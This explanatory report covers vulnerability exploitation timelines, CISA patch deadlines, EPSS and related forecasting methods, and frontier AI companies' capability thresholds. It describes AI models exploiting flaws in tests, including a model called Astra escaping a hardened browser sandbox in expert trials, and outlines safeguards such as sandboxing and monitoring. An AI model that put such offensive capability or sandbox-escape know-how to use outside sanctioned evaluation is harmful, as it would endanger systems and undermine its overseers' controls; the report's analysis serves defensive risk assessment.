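VulnCheck starts the clock when a flaw's CVE identifier is published and stops it at the earliest evidence of exploitation. It includes every flaw first known to be exploited in a given period, however old the flaw is. Its median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, yet the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) help to explain this:

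| Time from CVE publication to known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| None, or exploited before publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10% | 11% |
| Over 2 years | 26% | 19% |

The share exploited within about a month of publication hardly changed, from 38 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026 (the first two rows combined). The median fell because more flaws were exploited between one month and one year after publication, and fewer after two years. This change should affect teams that leave low-rated flaws unrepaired for most of a year, but would barely affect those that repair everything within a month.

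The publication date is only a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw. Garrity (2026) warns in *State of Exploitation 2026* that a flaw exploited on that day is not always a zero-day.

Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses a narrower measure, the time until a flaw enters the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 to 28.5. CISA's catalogue is much more selective than VulnCheck's, with 245 additions in 2025 against 884. The choice of statistic greatly changes the race model's result. With a 14-day repair, the chance that an attack comes first is 11 per cent using VulnCheck's median of 80 days and 86 per cent using Rapid7's median of 5 days.

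### How much of the trend comes from AI

None of these organisations attributes most of the change to AI. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. It describes attackers using AI to do reconnaissance, deceive people and write malware, but does not treat 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

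Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may install ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, one of the sharpest accelerations in Mandiant's data. The groups now cooperate directly, and the first often installs the second's software during the break-in, which is a simpler explanation for the change than AI. A team that leaves a minor malware alert until the afternoon may therefore be relying on a delay that no longer exists.

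Verizon's 2026 breach report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so it also predates Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR: Vulnerability Exploits Overtake Credentials as Top Access Vector* reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20 per cent. Exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords for the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years, according to Help Net Security, although they had already led Mandiant's list for six years running. Verizon's figure measures how often attackers use flaws, not how quickly. The company suggests that AI may already play a part, but CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* says Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to slow patching.

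Garrity's report on the first half of 2026 is the only one of these that covers any time after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He calls the effect of AI "real but modest". Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with his counts for 2024 and 2025, even though the number of new CVEs had risen 45 per cent in six months. He also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the rate for all flaws.

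That last comparison is weak evidence of attackers' speed because it counts only flaws that AI helped to discover. It would miss a criminal who used AI to exploit a flaw that a person had found. The overall rate of exploitation is more useful, and it has stayed low. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that the share exploited was still near 1.4 per cent.

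The change is smaller than the N-day trial might suggest, but few people outside Anthropic's partner organisations could use Mythos Preview in its first months. Writing the exploit is also only part of the time to exploit, which includes choosing the flaw, finding targets and the delay before somebody notices the attack. If writing the exploit takes three weeks out of 80 days, a model that does it in one day cuts the total to about 60 days. An attacker already watching for new patches has much less of this other work to do and can attack nearly three weeks sooner.

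### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says the flaws could let hackers take control of government web servers without a password.

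Defenders normally have a head start while a flaw is secret. Word of the PHP2Shell flaw leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit it before defenders could fix it. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

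By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, October 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The next day, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that federal agencies had until 29 October to address the flaws, eight days after the fixes came out. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

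Working attacks existed within five days, so a 14-day deadline would have been too slow for any server that an attacker picked early. No mass attack had followed, perhaps because the flaws were difficult to exploit on many different sites, or because the shutdowns and hurried repairs left too few easy targets. People reacted quickly because the flaws were rated critical, whereas hardly anyone would take a website offline over a flaw rated 3.3.

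### Official deadlines

On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets new rules for US federal civilian agencies. One reason it gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The previous rules gave agencies 14 days to fix nearly every recent flaw in CISA's catalogue, as Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains, and six months to fix older ones. Agencies have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines, VulnCheck notes, or until 7 December 2026.

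The deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions. Agencies work out for themselves whether strangers can reach the system over a public network. CISA answers the others for each CVE: whether attackers have exploited the flaw, whether they can reliably automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all sixteen combinations, which fit into eight rows:

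| In CISA's catalogue | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline, partial control | Deadline, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
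| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

On an internal server, the one-byte Linux leak would belong in the top row if CISA judged that attackers could not automate the attack. An agency could then leave it unfixed until the next major upgrade. Combining the leak with a second flaw to gain total control would not change the deadline, because both deadlines in that row are the same.

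If a more capable model could reliably carry out every step of the attack, the answer to the automation question would change to yes and the agency's deadline would shorten to 60 days. CISA's scheme responds better to this kind of change than CVSS version 4.0, where the equivalent answer doesn't affect the score. But someone at CISA has to revise the answer, and the deadline for an internal system drops below 60 days only after attackers have exploited the flaw somewhere.

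CISA tried the scheme on the flaws at one large agency. Only 1 per cent needed repair within three days, and more than 60 per cent could wait for an upgrade. This is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but it relies on attackers leaving the deferred flaws alone. If an attacker targeted one of them and the median time to exploit was 60 days, a year's wait would give the attacker about a 99 per cent chance of exploiting it before it was fixed.

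### The limits of faster patching

Some companies have set far shorter deadlines than CISA's. One is a two-hour target, which Cloudflare criticises because it leaves no time for a day of regression tests.

In the race model, this objection is strongest when an attack is almost certain, as it seemed to be with PHP. If the median time to attack is one day, waiting a day for the tests raises the chance that the attack comes before the repair from 6 to 50 per cent, so a team may be right to skip them. A typical flaw has only a 1.4 per cent chance of ever being attacked, so the same wait raises the risk only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent. Skipping the tests is then worthwhile only if it causes an equally harmful fault in fewer than about one repair in 160.

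Cloudflare would rather make the delay matter less. It recommends putting defences in front of an application to block attacks before they reach the flaw, and designing programs so that a flaw in one part does not give access to the rest. It also wants companies to be able to install a repair everywhere at once, instead of waiting for each team to do it.

In the race model, a filter that stops nine attacks in ten lengthens the median time before an attack from one day to ten. The chance of an attack falls from 50 to 7 per cent during a day of testing, and from 88 to 19 per cent during a three-day repair. This assumes that attackers don't adapt. If AI lets them try ten times as often, or work out which requests get past the filter, the benefit disappears.

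Cloudflare sells such filters, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. The BBC and Wikimedia nevertheless did something similar but cruder when they limited access to their sites. A website filter would not help with the byte leak, because that attacker already has an account on the machine. The nearest equivalent is to let fewer people share the server or to keep the customer data elsewhere.

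## Ranking flaws by the likelihood of attack

Attackers never use most published flaws. A team that knew which ones they would use next could repair those and leave the rest, however severe. Several public methods try to predict this, and most rely on records of past attacks. Those records are useful while attackers behave much as they did last year, but much less so when attackers have just gained a new ability.

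### The EPSS forecast

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published CVE a probability that somebody will observe an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. FIRST publishes the scores for free and updates them daily.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) explains how the third version of the model was trained to make these forecasts. The model's builders gathered records of attempted attacks from four networks of sensors around the world. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw. A machine-learning program then built a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, to predict from a flaw's features whether anyone would try to exploit it.

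The program used 1,477 features. More than a thousand record which company made the software, since attackers prefer widely used products. Others cover the flaw's age, the type of coding mistake, its CVSS values, phrases in its description such as "remote attacker", and how often people mentioned it on Twitter. The most influential group of features records whether anyone has published exploit code.

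The original 2021 version used only 16 features and predicted attacks over a flaw's first year. Users found a year too long for planning monthly repairs, so the developers shortened the period to 30 days.

The current model, EPSS version 5, was released on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, an announcement from its developer, Empirical Security. The company tested how well versions 4 and 5 rank attacked flaws above the others, on a scale where guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 got 0.514 and version 5 got 0.633.

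None of the features Jacobs and colleagues list measures what attackers can do. The model reflects attacker capability indirectly, through the attack records used in training and through published exploit code, which shows that at least one person could write an exploit. If attackers spent last year on remote flaws in popular web software and ignored local flaws in Linux, the model will give local Linux flaws low scores, whether attackers ignored them because they were too hard to exploit or because something else was easier.

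The one-byte Linux leak, CVE-2024-47711, is one of these low scorers. On 4 May 2026, Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2024-47711* listed its EPSS score as 0.0 and ranked it above only about 7 per cent of flaws. Four days later, OpenCVE listed the score as less than 1 per cent, or "very low". Both scores predate version 5, but were listed after Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview had used the leak to take over a machine.

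### Records of past attacks

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, usually called the KEV list, records flaws that have already been used in attacks and does not forecast future ones. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that somebody has used it in an attack, and a clear remedy, such as an update. A failed attempt counts, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw, researching it or writing a demonstration exploit does not.

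CISA also says it does not consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. Attackers' capability therefore affects the list only after they have used it and somebody has noticed. Anthropic's exploit for the byte leak was security research, so it could not put the flaw on the list, and on 8 May 2026 OpenCVE showed the flaw as unlisted.

The list is reliable about the flaws it includes but covers only a small part of what attackers try to exploit. Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 different flaws in December 2022, and the list contained 5.9 per cent of them. The gap is partly deliberate, because CISA concentrates on systems that matter to the US government and critical infrastructure.

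Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, proposed a way to estimate what such lists miss. Their measure, LEV, is the probability that somebody has already observed an attack on a flaw. It uses the flaw's old EPSS scores, one for each 30-day window since publication. If a score is the chance of an observed attack in its window, then one minus the score is the chance of none. Multiplying these gives the chance of no observed attack in any window:

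LEV = 1 − (1 − EPSS₁) × (1 − EPSS₂) × … × (1 − EPSSₙ)

If the last window is shorter than 30 days, the formula reduces its score in proportion. One example in the paper is a flaw in SupportCandy, a website add-on. The flaw's score was usually about 0.05 and never rose above 0.16 in 20 windows, but these small chances combine to give an LEV of 0.70.

Mell and Spring treat the result as a lower bound. They argue that EPSS ignores past attacks and so underrates flaws that attackers have already used, since attackers tend to return to an exploit that works. EPSS does take some account of past attacks, because Jacobs and colleagues include membership of CISA's list among its features. The error in LEV is unknown, because testing it would require attack data that isn't public. To set priorities, Mell and Spring suggest using the higher of EPSS and LEV, and giving any flaw on a list of exploited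 vulnerabilities a probability of 1.

LEV contains no information about attackers that EPSS lacks. If the byte leak's EPSS score had stayed at 0.1 per cent from publication until May 2026, its LEV would be just under 2 per cent.

### Judgements about what attackers can do

For Microsoft's Exploitability Index, which began in 2008, the company's own analysts sort flaws in Microsoft products into four categories: already exploited, more likely to be exploited, less likely, and unlikely. Microsoft uses "less likely" for flaws where an attacker would probably struggle to write a working exploit, for instance because it takes expertise or precise timing. That rating depends on an unusually explicit assumption about attackers' capability, which becomes doubtful once a model can supply the expertise.

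The index was not very accurate even before such models existed. Jacobs and colleagues cite several studies that found it a weak predictor. They also cite a Reuters report. According to its headline, Microsoft correctly predicted reliable exploits only 27 per cent of the time.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first version in 2019 after its staff criticised CVSS. The analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, following the branch for each answer to a decision, such as a repair deadline. Organisations can use different trees.

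CISA's June 2026 directive uses a tree of this kind, with four yes-or-no questions. Attackers' abilities affect the result mainly through the question about automation.

OpenCVE's history shows that CISA recorded three answers for the byte leak on 21 October 2024, the day the flaw became public: no exploitation, not automatable, and partial technical impact. Suppose a federal agency applies the directive to a research server that outside scientists log in to over the internet:

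1. The flaw is not on CISA's list (as of 8 May 2026).
2. Strangers can reach the server over a public network.
3. Attackers cannot automate the whole attack.
4. A successful attack gives partial control.

The agency has 60 days to repair the flaw. If CISA changed its fourth answer to total control, the deadline would fall to 14 days. If it also changed its third answer, the agency would have three days.

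It is not clear that CISA should change either answer. Mythos Preview needed a second flaw to gain total control, so "partial" still fairly describes the leak alone, and the tree has no entry for a chain of flaws.

The general SSVC scheme can record a laboratory exploit. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) lists three possible answers to the scheme's question about exploitation: none, proof of concept and active. Anthropic's exploit might justify moving the byte leak from "none" to "proof of concept". But the federal tree checks only whether the flaw is on CISA's list, so this change would not shorten an agency's deadline. OpenCVE showed no change to any of the three answers by 8 May.

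### How the methods lag behind a capability jump

The events that would raise the byte leak's rating differ from method to method:

| Method | What would raise the rating |
|---|---|
| EPSS | Public exploit code, more discussion online, or retraining on attacks against similar flaws |
| CISA's list | Reliable evidence that an attacker has tried to use the flaw |
| LEV | Higher EPSS scores |
| Exploitability Index | Nothing, since Linux is not a Microsoft product |
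| SSVC | New answers from an analyst |

An analyst can revise an SSVC answer as soon as attackers' abilities change, before anyone attacks. But somebody has to notice the change and go back through old answers. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* shows how to use EPSS scores as an input to the tree, which saves work but relies on a forecast based on past data.

EPSS updates its scores every day, but these updates mostly reflect new facts about each flaw. The relationship between those facts and the chance of attack changes only when the builders retrain the model. Version 3 learned from one year of attacks. Suppose attackers try 1 per cent of some class of flaws each month, and a capability jump raises this to 4 per cent. A model that gave equal weight to every month of the past year, and that its builders retrained three months after the jump, would estimate:

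(9 × 1% + 3 × 4%) / 12 = 1.75%

Its forecast would not reach 4 per cent until a full year after the jump. Version 5 came out about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so if its builders also used a year of data, most of that data came from before the announcement.

A model trained on a shorter history would catch up sooner but have fewer attacks to learn from. Jacobs and colleagues found little difference between training periods of six months, one year, two years and three years. However, their data contained no comparable jump, so the test cannot show which period would work best after one.

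EPSS can respond quickly when somebody publishes an exploit, but an attacker who has a model write one privately leaves no such trace. If people use models to publish exploits for thousands of flaws, published code may become a weaker sign that an attack is coming. Empirical Security says it improved how version 5 sorts published exploit code by the danger it indicates, which should help.

The sensor data are also biased towards attacks over a network, as Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge, because most sensors sit where a network meets the internet and recognise attacks from known patterns. Somebody using the byte leak has already logged in and works inside the machine, so attackers could exploit such a flaw for months while its EPSS score stayed close to zero.

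Despite all this, Anthropic has recommended EPSS to teams preparing for a surge of AI-found flaws, according to Empirical Security. The advice is reasonable because a team with thousands of flaws has to choose which to fix first, and a lagging forecast is much better than none. But such a forecast is weak support for leaving a particular flaw unfixed for years.

### What a laboratory exploit shows about a forecast

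Anthropic's exploit does not show that the byte leak's low EPSS score was wrong. The score is the estimated probability that someone will observe an attack on real systems within 30 days. Anthropic exploited the flaw on its own test machine, which shows that an attack is possible but not that any attacker has tried one.

An attack on a flaw with a low score does not prove the score wrong. If 1,000 flaws each have a 0.5 per cent chance of attack, attackers should try about five of them, and if they tried none, the scores would be too high. Testing such forecasts requires checking a large group of them together. For example, attackers should try about one in ten of the flaws with scores near 10 per cent.

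Jacobs and colleagues made this comparison for December 2022 and found a close match. They also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0. The model scored 0.0162, where zero is perfect. A low score is easier to get when attacks are rare. Attackers tried about 4 per cent of all flaws that month, so forecasting 4 per cent for every flaw would have scored about 0.04, which is still considerably worse than the model's score.

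A laboratory exploit should change a team's view of what the low score depends on. Before April 2026, a team could assume that attackers ignored the byte leak because it was nearly useless to them. The low score must now depend on attackers lacking the model, having no reason to use it on this flaw, or having easier ways in. Any of these conditions can change before the effect appears in attack records.

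### Whether severity predicts attack

Many teams still rank flaws by CVSS score. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014), was an influential early test of this habit. It applied a method that medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Those researchers compared smoking rates among lung cancer patients and similar people without the disease. Allodi and Massacci compared the share of high CVSS scores among flaws that attackers had exploited and similar unexploited flaws.

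One study concluded that repairing a flaw only because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. The existence of a demonstration exploit was a much better guide to which flaws would be attacked, and the sale of an exploit on criminal markets was better still. The study used an older version of CVSS and data on attacks from a period when people needed a long time to write an exploit.

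The newer data are somewhat kinder to severity. According to Jacobs and colleagues, a team that repaired every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or above would have dealt with 82.1 per cent of the flaws that attackers tried in December 2022. The other 17.9 per cent, or roughly 1,400 flaws, had low or medium ratings. But the team would have had to repair 58.1 per cent of all published flaws. These figures imply that a flaw rated high or critical was about 3.3 times as likely to attract an attack as one rated lower:

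(82.1 / 58.1) / (17.9 / 41.9) = 3.3

So severity did help predict which flaws would be attacked, but not well enough to narrow repairs to a manageable number. With EPSS, the team could have covered the same share of attacked flaws by repairing only 7.3 per cent of the total. Empirical Security says the severity threshold of 7 still includes more than half of all published flaws today.

Shaikh tested the scores against exploitation attempts in a laboratory. His system, FORGE, uses AI agents to build a small web application around a piece of vulnerable software and then attack it. A separate model rates the result on a scale from no evidence of exploitation to full compromise. Of 603 flaws, the agents triggered at least 409, or 67.8 per cent, at an average cost of $1.50 for each flaw tested.

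The success rate hardly varied with the EPSS score:

| EPSS score | Flaws triggered or exploited |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 68.0% |
| 1% to 10% | 67.7% |
| 10% or above | 62.5% |

The rate was equally flat across CVSS severity bands. Shaikh infers that neither score predicts how far an attacker can get once the conditions for an attack are in place.

The flat success rate of around 68 per cent is less striking than it looks in the table, because it mostly measures how often the software was easy to set up, which neither EPSS nor CVSS is meant to predict. In 179 of the 194 failures, the system could not build or start the test application, so the attack never began. Once an application was running, the agents triggered the flaw 96.5 per cent of the time. The highest EPSS band also contained only about 32 flaws.

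The applications lacked the defences of real systems, and the agents achieved full compromise in only 33 cases. Shaikh excluded memory flaws in C and C++ programs, so the test provides no evidence about flaws like the byte leak.

It does show that a low EPSS score is not evidence that a flaw is hard to exploit. Attackers have mostly ignored the low-scoring flaws in this sample, but a model could trigger them about as easily as the high-scoring ones. If attackers found a reason to target such flaws, they would have little difficulty exploiting them, at least on poorly defended systems.

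### The case against raising every rating

If a team cannot repair all its accepted flaws after a capability jump, moving them all up to "high" as a precaution would be a mistake, because the team could no longer use the ratings to decide which to repair first.

Jacobs and colleagues cite research finding that the median company repaired 15.5 per cent of its open vulnerabilities in a month, and a quarter of companies repaired less than 6.6 per cent. They also compared strategies that each repair about 15 per cent of all published flaws. Starting with the highest CVSS scores would have covered 33.5 per cent of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit over the following 30 days, compared with 90.4 per cent when starting with the highest EPSS scores.

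A team might have 1,000 open flaws and be able to repair 150 of them, while attackers will try to exploit 14. If the same rates apply, the team would repair about 13 of the 14 in time by following EPSS and about five by following CVSS. If it rated all 1,000 "high" and picked among them at random, it would repair about two.

The share of flaws that attackers use has also not jumped as their abilities have grown. Clubic reported that it was still near 1.4 per cent in mid-November, even though VulnCheck had already counted more than twice as many new vulnerabilities as in all of 2025 and attributed most of the increase to AI. On that evidence, about 98,600 of the year's first 100,000 vulnerabilities would not have been worth repairing urgently.

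Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix. Marking every report as urgent would not have given the maintainers more time to deal with them.

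NIST has faced the same problem with the NVD. NIST (2026) says it analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

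Since April, NIST has prioritised flaws in CISA's catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 presidential order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). Other flaws still get an entry in the database but no scheduled analysis. NIST also moved backlogged flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one.

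The decision is sensible triage, but it makes old ratings less likely to change. NIST used to re-analyse a CVE whenever its record was modified, but now does so only when it knows of a modification that materially affects its analysis. A CVE's record doesn't change when attackers become more capable, so the old analysis is likely to remain unless a user emails NIST to ask for a new one. EPSS forecasts may also become less accurate, since version 3 took its CVSS values, weakness types and vendor names from the NVD.

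Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4 per cent, attackers exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. The actual increase since 2025 may be smaller. VulnCheck counted 884 newly exploited flaws that year, including some old ones, while the CVE Program published a little over 48,000 entries, a ratio of about 1.8 per cent. A rise from 884 to 1,400 would be about 60 per cent.

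The 1.4 per cent figure is also wrong for a flaw that a team leaves in place for years, as teams tend to do with flaws they accept. Mell and Spring used LEV to estimate the share of CVEs that attackers had been observed exploiting as of January 2025. The estimates were 1.5 per cent for CVEs published since March 2023, 4.7 per cent for those published since February 2022 and 14.6 per cent for all CVEs. The estimates for older flaws rely on earlier, less accurate versions of EPSS, which probably explains some of the rise. But attackers have also had more time to exploit older flaws.

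More flaws also make a fixed repair capacity less effective. Suppose the team that could repair 150 of its 1,000 flaws now has 2,000, of which attackers will try 28. The team can now repair only 7.5 per cent of its flaws, and at about that level EPSS covered 82 per cent of attacked flaws, down from 90 per cent at the earlier level. The team therefore misses about five attacked flaws instead of one, even though attackers try the same share of flaws as before.

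## Capability thresholds at frontier AI companies

None of the methods for ranking flaws directly measures what attackers can do, but the companies that build the most capable AI models do measure what their models can do, because they have promised to match their safeguards to it. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a company commits to strengthening its safeguards or halting. A developer that tests for one can learn of a capability jump before attackers get the model. That would be a good time to reassess weaknesses that seemed tolerable when models were weaker.

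### What the companies grade

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish their capability thresholds in a framework. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from 15 April 2025. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 April 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on such frameworks.

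The table paraphrases the levels. Anthropic's come from version 3.0 (February 2026) unless marked, and Google's from version 3.0 (September 2025).

| Level | Cyber | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher |
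| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes production without people | Automates AI research fully, or makes progress about five times as fast for several months |
| Anthropic | No formal level in the May 2025 version, which kept the subject under study | Lower level: known kinds of weapon. Higher level: new kinds | Automates or greatly speeds up the work of large research teams |
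| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | Does the same for people with low to medium resources | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates a research team's work |

Google has since merged its AI research category with the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains.

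These frameworks are almost the reverse of CVSS. A CVSS analyst grades a flaw and assumes a well-prepared attacker, while a company applying one of these frameworks grades a model and assumes that there are flaws for it to exploit. In the formula that compares an attacker's capability with a weakness's difficulty, CVSS roughly estimates the difficulty and the frameworks roughly estimate the capability. The chance of a successful attack depends on the gap between the two, and neither CVSS nor the frameworks measure that gap.

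OpenAI's definition of Critical requires a model that can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", so a model that could exploit only the most severe flaws would not meet that part of the definition. The phrase describes the range of flaws a model can exploit, but it is not a reason to change the rating of any particular low-severity flaw.

### OpenAI's Critical level for cyber

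Scores on OpenAI's cyber tests rose steeply well before any model reached Critical. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest with planted targets, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent that November. On the scale used earlier for the Firefox test, the increase is 2.1 units in three months. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach High.

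Eight months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability, the next level up, in an upcoming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. On 1 September, the company confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had placed any model at this level.

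Astra might have seen the answers to ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in Chrome's V8, during training, so OpenAI assembled a second set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra executed arbitrary code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used much less output. In the process, it also found two zero-days and chained them together. In separate trials led by experts, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. These results came from a special form of access, not the model's default public configuration.

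OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text did not include a finished standard for Critical safeguards, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one.

In August, OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed protections for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and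 measures against misuse after release.

The rule's safeguards for a Critical model are supposed to cover its development. But OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical by testing it when it was already largely built, so only an earlier forecast could have triggered the safeguards in time.

### Anthropic's levels for biology

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, matched each capability level with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI notes that the company committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

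In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower biology threshold, which concerned significant help for people with basic technical training who wanted to make a known kind of weapon. According to the model's system card, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access alone scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it still applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters that block dangerous biology answers and stronger protection against theft of the model weights.

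Anthropic has since loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, citing more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and drops the automatic pause. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company's admission that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

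Anthropic now relies heavily on risk reports, in which it has to explain how a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. Version 3.4 also has rules for external review. A risk report can deal with a particular gap better than a level can, because the company has to argue about the safeguards that exist. But it is easier to write a persuasive report than to meet a fixed requirement.

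### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google's early-warning tests have an *alert threshold* set below the critical capability level, so that work on safeguards can begin before a model reaches that level.

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert in 2025. Google reported in the model card that the model had not reached the critical level, but that versions in the next few months might. The company responded by testing cyber ability more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. If the model had reached the critical level, Google would have needed a safety case. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* says that an internal governance body must approve the documented safety case before broad deployment.

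In version 3.1, Google DeepMind (2025, page since updated) added *tracked capability levels* in certain domains. The analysis of version 3.1 praises these levels and a higher security standard for model weights, but criticizes the new governance section as thin and Google for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

### Whether a company must reopen accepted gaps

When a model crosses a threshold, the company must justify its safeguards in terms of the total risk, but it does not have to justify each gap it previously accepted.

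OpenAI's text is typical. The company will not deploy a High model "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends what counts as sufficient. If a known gap in a filter was tolerable at High, OpenAI has to show at Critical that the risk is still small enough. It could do so by adding another layer of monitoring and leaving the gap alone. That may be sensible, since a harm that requires several steps stays unlikely if one of them is very hard. But nobody has to find the earlier decision to tolerate the gap, or check whether the reason for it still holds.

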